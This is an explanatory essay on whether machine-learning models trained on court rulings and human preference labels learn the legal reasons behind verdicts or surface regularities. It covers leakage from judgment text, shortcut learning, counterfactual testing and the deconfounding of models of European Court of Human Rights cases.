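# Do models trained on past human judgments learn reasons or surface regularities?

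## What would it mean for a model to learn the reasons behind past judgments?

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of what people decided. In legal judgment prediction, researchers train models on court rulings to predict the results of other cases. Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's choices between two answers. Both kinds of record contain decisions, but often little about the reasons for them. A model that reproduces the decisions may weigh the same considerations as the people who made them, or it may rely on wording, length and other features that happen to correlate with the decisions.

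Two imaginary models show the difference between learning reasons and learning surface regularities. Both take a short description of an employment tribunal case, in which a dismissed worker (the claimant) sues a former employer, and output "win" or "loss" for the worker. The hearing model outputs a win if the employer dismissed the worker without a hearing, and a loss otherwise. The phrase model outputs a loss if the description contains the words "claimant failed to", and a win otherwise. If every worker in the past cases who had no hearing won, every worker who had one lost, and the phrase appeared in the description of every lost case and no others, both models would be right about every past case.

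In a new case, a delivery firm dismissed a driver by text message without any meeting, and the description includes the words "claimant failed to return the van keys". The hearing model outputs a win and the phrase model a loss. If a clerk changes the wording to "claimant did not return the van keys", the phrase model switches to a win, though nothing about the dismissal has changed.

Both models are simplified versions of something real. Under the statutory code on workplace discipline from Acas (2015), the British public body for workplace relations, employers should let workers put their case before any decision. Tribunals take the code into account, and they can raise or lower an award by up to 25% when one side unreasonably failed to follow it. So a missing hearing counts in the worker's favor by the tribunal's own standard. It does not settle the matter alone, because a breach of the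 code does not in itself make an employer liable, and tribunals allow for an employer's size and resources. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained a simple model on UK tribunal decisions and found that "claimant failed to" was among the phrases it weighted heavily toward "loss". Judges often write such words once they know the outcome, which is a separate problem for research on court rulings.

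### How a model learns from verdicts

A label is the recorded verdict that a model learns to reproduce. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a collection of UK tribunal cases, pairs each case's facts and claims with an outcome. One entry concerns a business adviser who was made redundant at 70, after eight complete years of service at £124 a day, and claimed a redundancy payment. The label, "Claimant wins", does not show which of these details mattered to the decision.

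A model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, are of no use when training starts. The model takes in the facts and the claim and produces an output. The training program compares that output with the label, computes a penalty for the mismatch, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Over thousands of cases, the outputs come to match most of the labels. The simple model that Watson and colleagues examined uses 5,000 three-word phrases, each with one weight for "win", one for "loss" and one for "other". It scores each outcome by adding up the weights of the phrases in a description. A phrase gets a heavy weight because it helps to match the labels, regardless of whether a lawyer would consider it relevant.

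A model with enough weights could match its training labels by memorizing them, so researchers test it on cases they kept out of training. The share of these cases it gets right is its held-out accuracy. Watson and colleagues had 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, and they trained on 32,030 claims and tested on the other 1,128. Claims from one judgment share background facts, so they kept all the claims from each judgment in the same set. Held-out accuracy can overstate how much a model has learned. About 49% of the claims were losses, so a program that always outputs "loss" would be right about half the time. Watson and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores each outcome from 0 to 1 by balancing missed cases against false alarms, then averages those scores so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones. The always-"loss" program would get about 0.22.

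Held-out testing catches memorization, but it does not distinguish the hearing model from the phrase model. Both models still score 100% on any randomly held-out tenth of the past cases, because the phrase predicts a loss there just as it does in the rest.

### Learning from choices between two answers

Chatbot developers use a different kind of label, called a preference label. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the label records that choice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an influential version of the method that used short clips of a system's behavior instead of chatbot answers. People watched two clips and marked one as better, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them. Developers train a reward model on such choices to score each answer or clip, then use the scores to train or judge another model.

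The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, it is common to write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

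Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is about 0.31 here if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, training raises B's score relative to A's.

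Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same question affect the probabilities. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) proves that adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 102 and 101 are equivalent to 2 and 1. A raw score therefore doesn't measure how good an answer is. Researchers can check the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

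That check has the same limitation as the one in law. Zhao describes two answers to a medical question, a cautious one that admits uncertainty and a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The rater prefers the cautious answer, but the label does not show how much the rater cared about caution versus concision. A reward model would match this label whether it gave credit for the caveat or for length.

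### Three things people call the judge's reasons

"The judge's reasons" can mean the considerations that justify a verdict, whatever moved the judge to reach it, or what the judge wrote down afterwards. These are often the same, but they can differ.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favor an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations the person acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Someone with only the record of the decision could not tell which reason motivated the Chancellor. The entry also allows for facts that explain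 an action without favoring it or figuring in the person's thinking, as when a defendant's manner sways a judge without the judge noticing.

The reasons judges write down can differ from what influenced their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 32 US federal judges each had 55 minutes to decide a lightly modified appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant between judges. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the decision under appeal differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. With so few judges, the size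 of the gap is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce one so large (p < .01). *Judges in the Lab*, a larger experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, also found little effect of precedent, one that was barely detectable.

A model trained on thousands of rulings like these could score well on held-out cases by tracking the defendant's characteristics. In one sense it would have learned the judges' reasons, because those characteristics influenced their rulings. Here, however, a reason means a consideration that counts for or against a verdict by the standard the judge is applying. The rationale of a decision is the rule or set of reasons that justifies it, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

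The mention of a standard matters because standards change. In July, Acas (2026) began consulting on a draft code that encourages employers to try to resolve problems informally before starting formal proceedings. The current code mentions this only in a foreword, outside its statutory part. If the draft takes effect, tribunals will have to take such efforts into account in relevant cases, so an informal talk will become a reason for their decisions. For people who rate chatbot answers, the standard is usually a set of instructions, which can change from one project to the next.

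### Surface regularities and shortcuts

A surface regularity is a feature that correlates with the verdicts in the data but is not a legal reason for them. The phrase "claimant failed to" is one example. A legally irrelevant trait of the defendant is another, even where it swayed the judges.

A shortcut is a decision rule based on surface regularities. It works on the usual test data but fails when those regularities break. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term this meaning and applied it to a range of failures that different fields had described under different names. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the top left or bottom right. The network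 did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes.

At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that tests on pictures from the same source can't distinguish these rules, so the test pictures need different positions or sizes. They also concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer, and people simply expect shape. Judgments provide more basis for identifying the intended rule, because the standard the judge applies determines which considerations are relevant, at least where that standard is clear. Why the network learned position when it could have used shape is a separate question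 about which rules are easy to learn in training.

### A working test

The stars and moons suggest how to test for reasons. A model has learned a reason to the extent that its output changes when the reason changes and stays put when only the accompaniments change. To apply this, researchers build counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one chosen feature. For the van driver, two such edits give four versions of the case:

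| Hearing before dismissal? | Wording in the description | Hearing model | Phrase model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "claimant did not return the van keys" | win | win |
| No | "claimant failed to return the van keys" | win | loss |
| Yes | "claimant did not return the van keys" | loss | win |
| Yes | "claimant failed to return the van keys" | loss | loss |

The hearing model responds to the hearing and never to the wording, and the phrase model does the reverse. The test needs both halves because a program that outputs "loss" for everything ignores the hearing as well as the wording.

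Real models usually respond to both the reasons and the wording. Suppose a model gives the driver a 0.80 chance of winning in the first version, 0.35 when a hearing is added, and 0.70 when the only change is from "did not" to "failed to". Adding the hearing lowers the estimate by 45 percentage points, while changing the phrase lowers it by 10. This model has learned a good deal about hearings but still relies slightly on the phrase.

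A model's probabilities are a better test than its verdicts alone, because one reason can outweigh another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause is a stronger reason not to. Similarly, a missing hearing might count for the worker in a case the worker loses anyway. If the model's verdict stays at "loss" when the hearing is removed, the model may have given the missing hearing no weight, or it may have given it the proper weight, which was not enough to change the outcome. In the second case, the model's probability that the worker wins should still rise. For a model that outputs only verdicts, the informative pairs are close cases, in which the reason should change the outcome.

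The result also holds for only one condition at a time. The Acas code has separate provisions on investigating the facts, notifying the worker in writing, allowing a companion at the meeting and offering an appeal. A model could respond correctly to facts about the hearing but ignore those about the appeal. Whether it has learned "the reasons" must therefore be answered separately for each consideration, and the answer may differ between misconduct and poor performance cases.

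Much the same idea can guide training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the attributes that ought to matter in an answer, such as factuality, and then rewrite answers so that one attribute gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore other differences between answers, they pair two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and train the reward model toward a tie, a preference probability of 0.5. They acknowledge that the rewrites are approximations and that length, for instance, may change along with clarity. The same problem arises in testing, because an edit that adds a hearing to a case description also adds words. A careful comparison therefore needs a control edit that adds about as many legally irrelevant words.

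*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a distinction in recent work between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Counterfactual pairs require more than acceptable outputs on ordinary cases, but they cannot establish full competence, because a model might pass every pair a tester thought to write and still fail on one that nobody wrote.

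## Do systems that predict court rulings forecast them or read them off the judgment?

Most systems that researchers describe as predicting court rulings take their input from the published judgment, which a court issues after deciding the case. A model that scores well on this text could have learned what persuades courts, or it could be detecting signs of the result that no document available to a lawyer before the hearing would contain.

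Some early work avoided this problem. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (O'Sullivan and Beel, 2019) describes a statistical model that researchers built from the US Supreme Court's earlier cases before the 2002 term began, then checked against the new decisions as they came in. The model got 75% of the results right, and leading academics got 59%, according to *The robot judge*, a Legal Futures news report. The model used variables summarizing each case, so somebody had to code every case by hand.

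In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues used text instead. The court hears complaints, mostly from individuals, that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The team collected 584 cases: 250 about torture and degrading treatment, 80 about the right to a fair trial, and 254 about private and family life. The court had found a violation in half the cases in each group, so guessing would be right half the time. Their program counted the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases in each group, clustered related ones into 30 topics, and learned a weight for each feature. On cases not used in training, the best version was right 79% of the time on average. The public announcement, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), described this as 79% accuracy in predicting the court's decisions.

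The text came from the judgments in those same 584 cases. Aletras and colleagues removed the section that announces the verdict but kept the court's account of the procedure, the facts and the law. They had no access to the parties' applications and briefs, so they used the judgments as what they called a "(crude) proxy". They wrote that the method would carry over to real applications if these were similar enough to the judgments.

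The most useful single section was the court's account of the circumstances of the case, which gave 76% accuracy on average, compared with 62% for the section on the law. Aletras and colleagues saw some support here for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The comparison is weak because 360 of the 584 cases had no law section. Aletras and colleagues explain the missing sections by saying that these cases were inadmissible and ended in "no violation", but in every group more cases lacked the section than ended that way, so there must be another explanation for the rest. Researchers at the University of Groningen later found that the extracted text still contained some of the court's arguments, including references to the outcome, which inflated the scores. With the extraction corrected and nine articles of the Convention covered,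 their average accuracy was 75%.

### How the facts section takes shape

Even a perfect extraction would leave a deeper problem, which a legal referee raised before the paper appeared (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2016). The referee pointed out that nobody can analyze the facts section of a judgment until the court hands the judgment down. The referee worried less about outright bias than about reasonable differences in emphasis. The people who draft the facts also help reach the legal conclusion, so they know which facts will matter and give those more space.

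In the published version, Aletras and colleagues accept that the court's wording may be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome", but give three reasons to think the effect is limited. The court has little power to investigate and mostly adopts the facts that national courts have already established. It has to appear impartial. The parties dispute the legal significance of the facts, but rarely the facts as the judgment states them. These are good reasons to doubt that the court invents or distorts facts, but they are a much weaker response to the referee's point about emphasis, because two accurate and undisputed summaries of the same events can include different details.

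In courts that hear witnesses, the judge also settles disputes about what happened. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) describes how each side revises its account in reply to the other, and how witnesses may change their statements at the hearing. The judge then chooses between the accounts and records the facts relevant to the legal rule.

Suppose the van driver from the earlier example says nobody invited him to a meeting, while the delivery firm says it emailed an invitation and he ignored it. The tribunal believes the driver, and its judgment states as fact that the firm did not invite him. A model given this sentence receives the tribunal's answer to the question that decided the case. This is leakage, meaning that the input contains information that gives away the answer and that nobody would have in real use. A search for words such as "dismissed" or "succeeds"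 would not detect it, because the sentence does not mention who won.

The example also shows that a model can learn a reason for a ruling without being able to forecast it. The hearing model, which outputs a win when there was no hearing, would get this case right by relying on a proper legal consideration, but the driver couldn't use it until the tribunal had decided whom to believe. The reverse can also happen. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reached an average accuracy of 65% on human rights cases using only the judges' surnames. Surnames may reflect judges' personal tendencies, but they contain no legal reason for any verdict.

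### Three tasks called prediction

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) divides the research into three tasks that differ in the information the model is given: outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation and outcome forecasting.

Outcome identification means finding the verdict stated in a judgment's text, which is useful when courts publish many judgments without labelling the results. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically identifying eviction cases and outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts*, wanted to know how often Dutch courts evict tenants. A search for the Dutch words for "cancellation", "eviction" and "leave" in the decision gave the right outcome in 86% of 912 judgments. Most of its mistakes were in cases where the tenant stayed, because a judge who writes that eviction is not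 necessary also uses the word "eviction". A trained model that used the last 2,500 characters of each judgment was right on 92% of a test set of 350. Both programs find a verdict already in the judgment, so neither is forecasting or needs to understand landlord and tenant law.

Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result, using their text with the verdict removed. The 2016 human rights study did this. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* also fits the definition, since its facts come from the tribunals' judgments. It considers the debate over terms but keeps the word "prediction" because it deliberately excluded explicit information about outcomes from the input.

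Forecasting a ruling requires text that existed before it, such as a claim form, a brief or the court's summary of a pending case.

A model can be excellent at identifying an outcome stated in a judgment and poor at categorising cases by outcome once those statements are removed. *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions* (Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues, 2023) uses 987 French appeal rulings on whether the children of separated parents should live with their mother, their father or each in turn. Because French judges scatter information about the result throughout a ruling, people with legal training labelled every segment as facts, the earlier judgment, reasons, the decision or none of these. Given the decision and the earlier judgment, the best model was right 96% of the time. Given only the facts and the reasons, no model exceeded 57%, compared with 50% for always answering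 "mother".

Lawyers and laypeople who saw the same facts and reasons for 100 of the rulings got between 89% and 96% right, so the missing decision alone does not explain the models' failure. The text contained considerations that led people to the result, but the models could not follow them. Vaudaux and colleagues trained small, now outdated language models on fewer than 700 rulings, so current models may not fail in the same way. The human scores also don't measure forecasting, since the judges' reasons argue for the result they reached.

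Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023, and found that only 12, about 7%, used data suited to forecasting. Of those 12, 7 used text. Another 3 papers used private data, so outsiders could not tell whether it was suitable. Most of the others took the facts section of a judgment as the input and the verdict in the same judgment as the label. Some reported accuracies of 98% or 99%. Large public collections encouraged this use of judgments. Of the 171 papers, 78 concerned courts in China, where one benchmark contains over two million cases. Pasquale and Cashwell had objected to the practice in 2018, as part of a wider argument against prediction in law.

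In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) build on the survey and compare the practice to teaching to the test. They note that leakage is well known in machine learning and affects hundreds of papers across the sciences. Their summary is a little harsher than the survey supports, because they write as though the models' input generally included the verdict. Many research teams removed the verdict but could not remove its influence on the rest of the text, and the size of that influence is harder to establish.

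### Scores on text from before the ruling

The most direct evidence comes from running the same models on the same cases, with text written before the ruling and with text from the judgment itself. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021). When the court takes certain complaints forward, it sends the government concerned a summary of the applicant's account of the facts, with questions to answer. It publishes these summaries, often years before it rules. The team matched the summaries to the court's decisions, then trained one set of models on the summaries and another on the facts sections of the judgments.

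In each run, the models were trained on earlier cases and tested on those the court decided in a later year. The table gives the macro-F1 scores of a simple phrase-weighting model and of H-BERT, a neural language model that processes the facts one by one and then combines them.

| Year of test cases | Phrase model, judgment facts | Phrase model, earlier summary | H-BERT, judgment facts | H-BERT, earlier summary |
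|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Forecasting rulings from the earlier summaries was clearly harder than identifying them from judgment text in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. The gap was widest in 2019, the year Medvedeva and McBride cite, when H-BERT scored 0.92 on judgment text and 0.64 on the summaries. From 2016 to 2018, H-BERT lost 16 to 18 points when it had to forecast, and the phrase model lost 11 to 13. In 2020 the gap vanished or reversed because scores on judgment text fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the countries involved and the court's policies, found nothing that would explain the drop, and treated the year as an anomaly.

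In those four years, H-BERT outperformed the phrase model on judgment text but barely did so on the summaries. If its advantage had come from learning more about what makes a state's conduct a violation, more of it should have carried over. The team's version of H-BERT was also given only the first eight facts of each case, and they note that the opening facts generally concern the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint come later. This makes it hard to attribute the model's score of 0.92 to the considerations that decided the cases.

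The judgments' facts sections were about 2,000 words long, and the summaries about 1,800. To check whether this difference mattered, the researchers cut the facts sections to the length of the summaries and retrained the phrase model. Its scores barely fell, and the 2019 score rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The researchers concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts.

That conclusion needs a caution, because the summaries contain less evidence as well as less hindsight. A summary gives only the applicant's side, while the facts section of a judgment is written after the court has heard from the government and examined the case. A model working from the summary would therefore make more mistakes even if there were no leakage. The errors fit this explanation. On the 2019 summaries, the phrase model scored 0.73 on violations but only 0.57 on cases without one, as one would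 expect if the state's defense were missing. The drop from judgment text to summaries thus combines the loss of leaked information with the loss of legitimate evidence, and the experiment can't separate them. Adding the government's written reply to the summary would help separate them, because the reply also predates the ruling, so any improvement would come from evidence rather than hindsight.

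Medvedeva and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers tested six machine-learning systems on predicting whether a bar association would investigate a complaint against an American lawyer or close it. With only the text of the complaint, the best F1 score was 0.52, weighted by how common each outcome was. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers added the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations after the complaint was filed. The codes don't state the result, but they reflect how an official interpreted the complaint. Whether they count as leakage depends on who will use the forecast, since the staff who later handle the file have the codes but a complainant writing the complaint doesn't.

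The European court's summaries raise the same issue. They include the court's own questions, which often show how it characterizes the complaint in law. The court sends out these summaries for only about 15% to 20% of applications, and someone deciding whether to apply does not have one. Forecasting from the applicant's own papers would probably be even harder than forecasting from the summaries.

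Genuine forecasts have had similar success in other courts. Medvedeva and McBride list accuracies of 67% from plaintiffs' claims and 61% from complaint documents. For the US Supreme Court, models that used variables coded by experts reached 70%, and one that added the oral arguments reached 74%. For the European court's summaries, an early study reached 75%, but later work reached only 65% to 68%. The highest figure, 79%, came from a study that added data on the weather and news trends, neither of which is a legal reason for a ruling. The 12 papers report scores between 56% and 79%, with most of the accuracies between 60% and 75%.

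These percentages mean little without the score of a constant guess. In the 2019 test on the European court, 311 of the 540 cases were violations, so always answering "violation" would be right 58% of the time. The two models in the table scored 67% and 65% from the summaries. In 2020 the constant guess would have scored 67%, better than any of the models. O'Sullivan and Beel's models, which used judgment text, fell further behind. They were trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations but tested on the mix that occurs in practice, where about nine in ten fair-trial judgments find a violation. The models were right 69% of the time, while a rule that always chose the usual outcome was right 87% of the time. That rule can't spot the unusual cases, but its score shows that 70% accuracy may be weak evidence of what a model has learned.

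Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reported that average accuracy on judgment text fell to between 58% and 68% when they trained on past cases and tested on later ones. Courts change how they interpret the law, and new kinds of dispute arise. Random held-out testing hides the effect of these changes, because it lets a model train on cases decided after the ones it has to classify. Kapoor and colleagues add that outcomes can depend on details missing from the available documents and on how particular judges interpret the arguments. Low accuracy therefore does not show that a model has failed to learn reasons. Even a model that applied employment law perfectly would get some forecasts wrong, because some cases depend on which witness the tribunal believes.

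### Masking the giveaway phrases

For most courts, researchers can't repeat the European comparison because they can't get documents from before the ruling. In the UK employment tribunals, the claim form and the employer's response would be suitable, but researchers have little access to either. Watson and colleagues therefore looked for leakage in the judgment text and tried to remove it. Researchers working on French rulings had attempted something similar in 2017, masking case descriptions to reveal as little as possible about the result. COHUBICOL's *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, an entry in a guide to legal technologies, warns that much research of this kind is still not forecasting.

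Each claim in the UK study came with a description, typically a few words long, and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. Language models had extracted both from the judgments. The instructions for the fact summaries were designed to keep outcomes out, but some got through. Two PhD students specializing in employment law checked the 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them marked leakage in 289 (25.6%). All but one of the trained models scored higher on the marked claims than on the others. The exception was a model that used only single words, which cannot pick up a phrase such as "judgment for claimant".

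To find out which phrases were responsible, the team had a language model, DeepSeek, examine the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple model used. DeepSeek did not have the weights or the outcomes. It flagged 200 phrases, 4% of the total, as plausibly disclosing a result. The researchers then ran the simple model in four ways, with macro-F1 here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
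|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

The two PhD students, who predicted the outcomes from the same short texts, scored about 51, so 200 phrases were enough to outperform people with legal training. Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit giveaway phrases when they can. But the model trained without those phrases lost less than a point, so they think it could still extract genuine legal signals from the remaining text.

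The figures allow a less reassuring reading. Using only the flagged phrases gives nearly the same score as the full model, and so does using only the remaining text, so the two must carry much of the same information. The remaining text may describe facts that led to the outcomes, while the flagged phrases merely restate the results. But the remaining text may also contain plenty of hindsight that DeepSeek did not flag. A description without "claimant failed to" could still say that the worker "provided no evidence" of a promised bonus, which is a tribunal's finding in different words. The score of 61.62 is compatible with either explanation.

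A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently checked whether 30 phrases sampled from the list were leakage, and they agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, compared with about 50% expected from a coin toss. Watson and colleagues argue that their experiments need a list with many strong giveaways more than a precise one. That is reasonable for showing that leakage exists, but it is weaker support for the claim that little leakage remains after masking, because that claim depends on what the list missed.

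The list also seems to include phrases that are not leakage. Watson and colleagues present "unauthorised deduction from", one of the strongest phrases for "win", as a giveaway, but it may only name a type of claim, in which a worker says that the employer withheld wages. The worker would know the type of claim before going to the tribunal, so if such claims succeed more often than others, a model can legitimately use the phrase to forecast, even though the type of claim is not itself a reason for a worker to win. Such errors mean that the score of 56.07 overstates what leakage alone can achieve, while giveaways missing from the list would make 61.62 too high an estimate of performance without leakage.

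The differences are also small for a test of 1,128 claims, where chance alone could move a single score by two or three points in either direction. Comparing models on the same claims is more precise, but claims from the same judgment tend to resemble each other, which reduces that precision. The 0.65-point loss after retraining may therefore be due to chance, and the 1.42-point drop from masking at test time is only modest evidence that the original model relied on the flagged phrases.

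Masking also cannot undo the selection of facts. If the tribunal believed the van driver, the summary will say that the firm never invited him to a meeting, and no list of phrases would flag that sentence. The students' instructions do not cover this kind of leakage either, because they defined leakage as the text revealing the outcome and had the students choose "none" when neither text stated it explicitly. The claims the students left unmarked are therefore free of obvious giveaways, but the facts in them still rest on the tribunal's findings.

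The students were to spend about a minute and a half on each claim, whereas the model had learned from its training claims how often each type of claim ends in each result. Knowing these frequencies is a large advantage here because "loss" includes claims that the worker withdrew or settled. The model could beat the students by using these frequencies, through leakage, or both, without understanding employment law any better. In the French study, people did far better than the models, but they could see the judges' reasons.

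Courts publish many of their judgments, so the ruling may also be in a large language model's training data, and removing hindsight from the input would not help. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar effect in programming. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved most problems on a coding contest site that were published before its training data ended, but failed on later ones. Medvedeva and McBride recommend a test that avoids both problems. Researchers would collect documents from pending cases, record the model's outputs, and wait for the courts to rule. Medvedeva and McBride do not object to training on published judgments, provided that the test uses only what was available before the decision.

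## Do legal models use the facts that lawyers consider relevant?

A judgment with its verdict removed still contains surface regularities, such as the length of the text or the country being sued. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), Santosh, Xu and colleagues looked for such regularities and trained models to ignore them. They then checked whether the models relied more on the passages that an expert on the court considered relevant.

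One of their two collections contained about 11,000 cases, each labeled by whether the court had found any violation. Of the 3,549 training cases labeled "non-violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning that the court had rejected them on formal or procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint. The court lays out these decisions differently. Admissible cases introduce the applicant and the applicant's lawyer in a separate procedure section, which the collection leaves out. Inadmissible cases usually give the same details in a standard sentence at the start of the facts section. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the non-violation cases and only 17% of the violation cases. Because the procedure section comes first in admissible cases, the first paragraph number in the facts section also differed, at 6.1 on average for violations and 1.8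 for non-violations.

A neural model trained on this text reached a macro-F1 of 81.2 out of 100. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same model scored 51.2, about what coin tosses would give. A model trained from the start without the numbers scored 82.7, so the first model depended on them even though they weren't needed for a high score. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case could also flip a trained model's output.

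### Training a model to ignore distractions

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete once somebody notices them. To find distractions that nobody suspected, Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees, each at most three questions deep, to predict outcomes from single words. After each round, they removed the words the trees had used and trained new trees. The expert on the court, who was one of the researchers, then sorted the collected words into relevant and spurious. For predicting whether there was any violation, she marked eight words as spurious: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph".

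She counted a word as relevant if it could, by itself, enter into a legal argument. This test works well for "paragraph", but some of her choices for other tasks are more debatable. For example, she classed "arrested", "detained" and "religious" as spurious, although the Convention limits when a state may detain people and protects freedom of religion. She excluded "religious" on the grounds that the court decides such cases on criteria like tolerance and pluralism, so the word alone cannot decide a case.

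The training method relied on the way these models work in two stages. The first stage turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the second turns the representation into a verdict. The researchers attached extra networks, called discriminators, that tried to guess the country, the length of the text and the presence of the spurious words from the same representation. Training improved the discriminators in the usual way, but it reversed the corrections that passed from them back to the first stage. The representation therefore changed in whatever direction made the discriminators' guesses worse. In effect, the main model learned to minimize

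penalty(verdict) − λ₁ · penalty(country) − λ₂ · penalty(length) − λ₃ · penalty(words)

where each penalty is larger when the corresponding guesses are worse, and each λ sets how strongly training discourages that distraction.

To compare the models with the expert, the researchers used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to an output, and combined the estimates for each paragraph. If the expert had marked five paragraphs in a case, they took the model's five highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the percentage that she had also marked. The table gives results for two tasks: predicting whether the court found any violation, and predicting which of the articles that the applicant invoked the court found violated. The second task uses a second collection that contains only admissible cases.

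| Model | Any violation: overlap with expert | Any violation: macro-F1 | Invoked articles: overlap with expert | Invoked articles: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.2 | – | 36.7 | – |
| Trained on the original text | 29.7 | 81.2 | 41.4 | 68.2 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 67.3 |
| Numbers removed, other distractions discouraged | 34.5 | 81.5 | 44.9 | 69.3 |

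On the first task, the original model had a macro-F1 of 81.2, but the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions matched the expert's choices barely more often than a random selection would. Discouraging the model from relying on distractions raised this overlap by almost five points but left the macro-F1 nearly unchanged, so the score did not reflect the difference between these models.

Even the best model shared only about a third of its top paragraphs with the expert on that task, and Santosh and colleagues suspect that it had partly shifted to other spurious features that their method did not catch. The way overlap was measured could also explain the low figure. Integrated gradients only estimates what a model relies on. One expert marked the paragraphs for the first task, and nobody measured how far two experts would agree, so the highest overlap a model could reasonably reach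 is unknown. The samples were also small, with 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the second. The full method's gain over removing the paragraph numbers alone was statistically significant on the first task (p = 0.013) but not on the second (p = 0.071).

### Why rejected claims are harder to predict

A model can also score well by recognizing what a case is about. In the second collection, the court found a violation in 85% of the cases where the applicant invoked the right to a fair trial, 87% of those about the protection of property, and 31% of those about discrimination. A model that learned only these rates would usually be right about fair-trial claims.

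In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) tested whether models could recognize claims that the court rejected. The usual label for each article is 1 if the court found a violation and 0 otherwise, so a 0 can mean either that the court rejected the claim or that the applicant never made it. They used the court's records to identify which claims applicants had made, then trained simple models to predict either violations or rejected claims. The best F1 score, out of 100, was 75.1 for violations and 10.1 for rejected claims, where random guessing scored 11.1.

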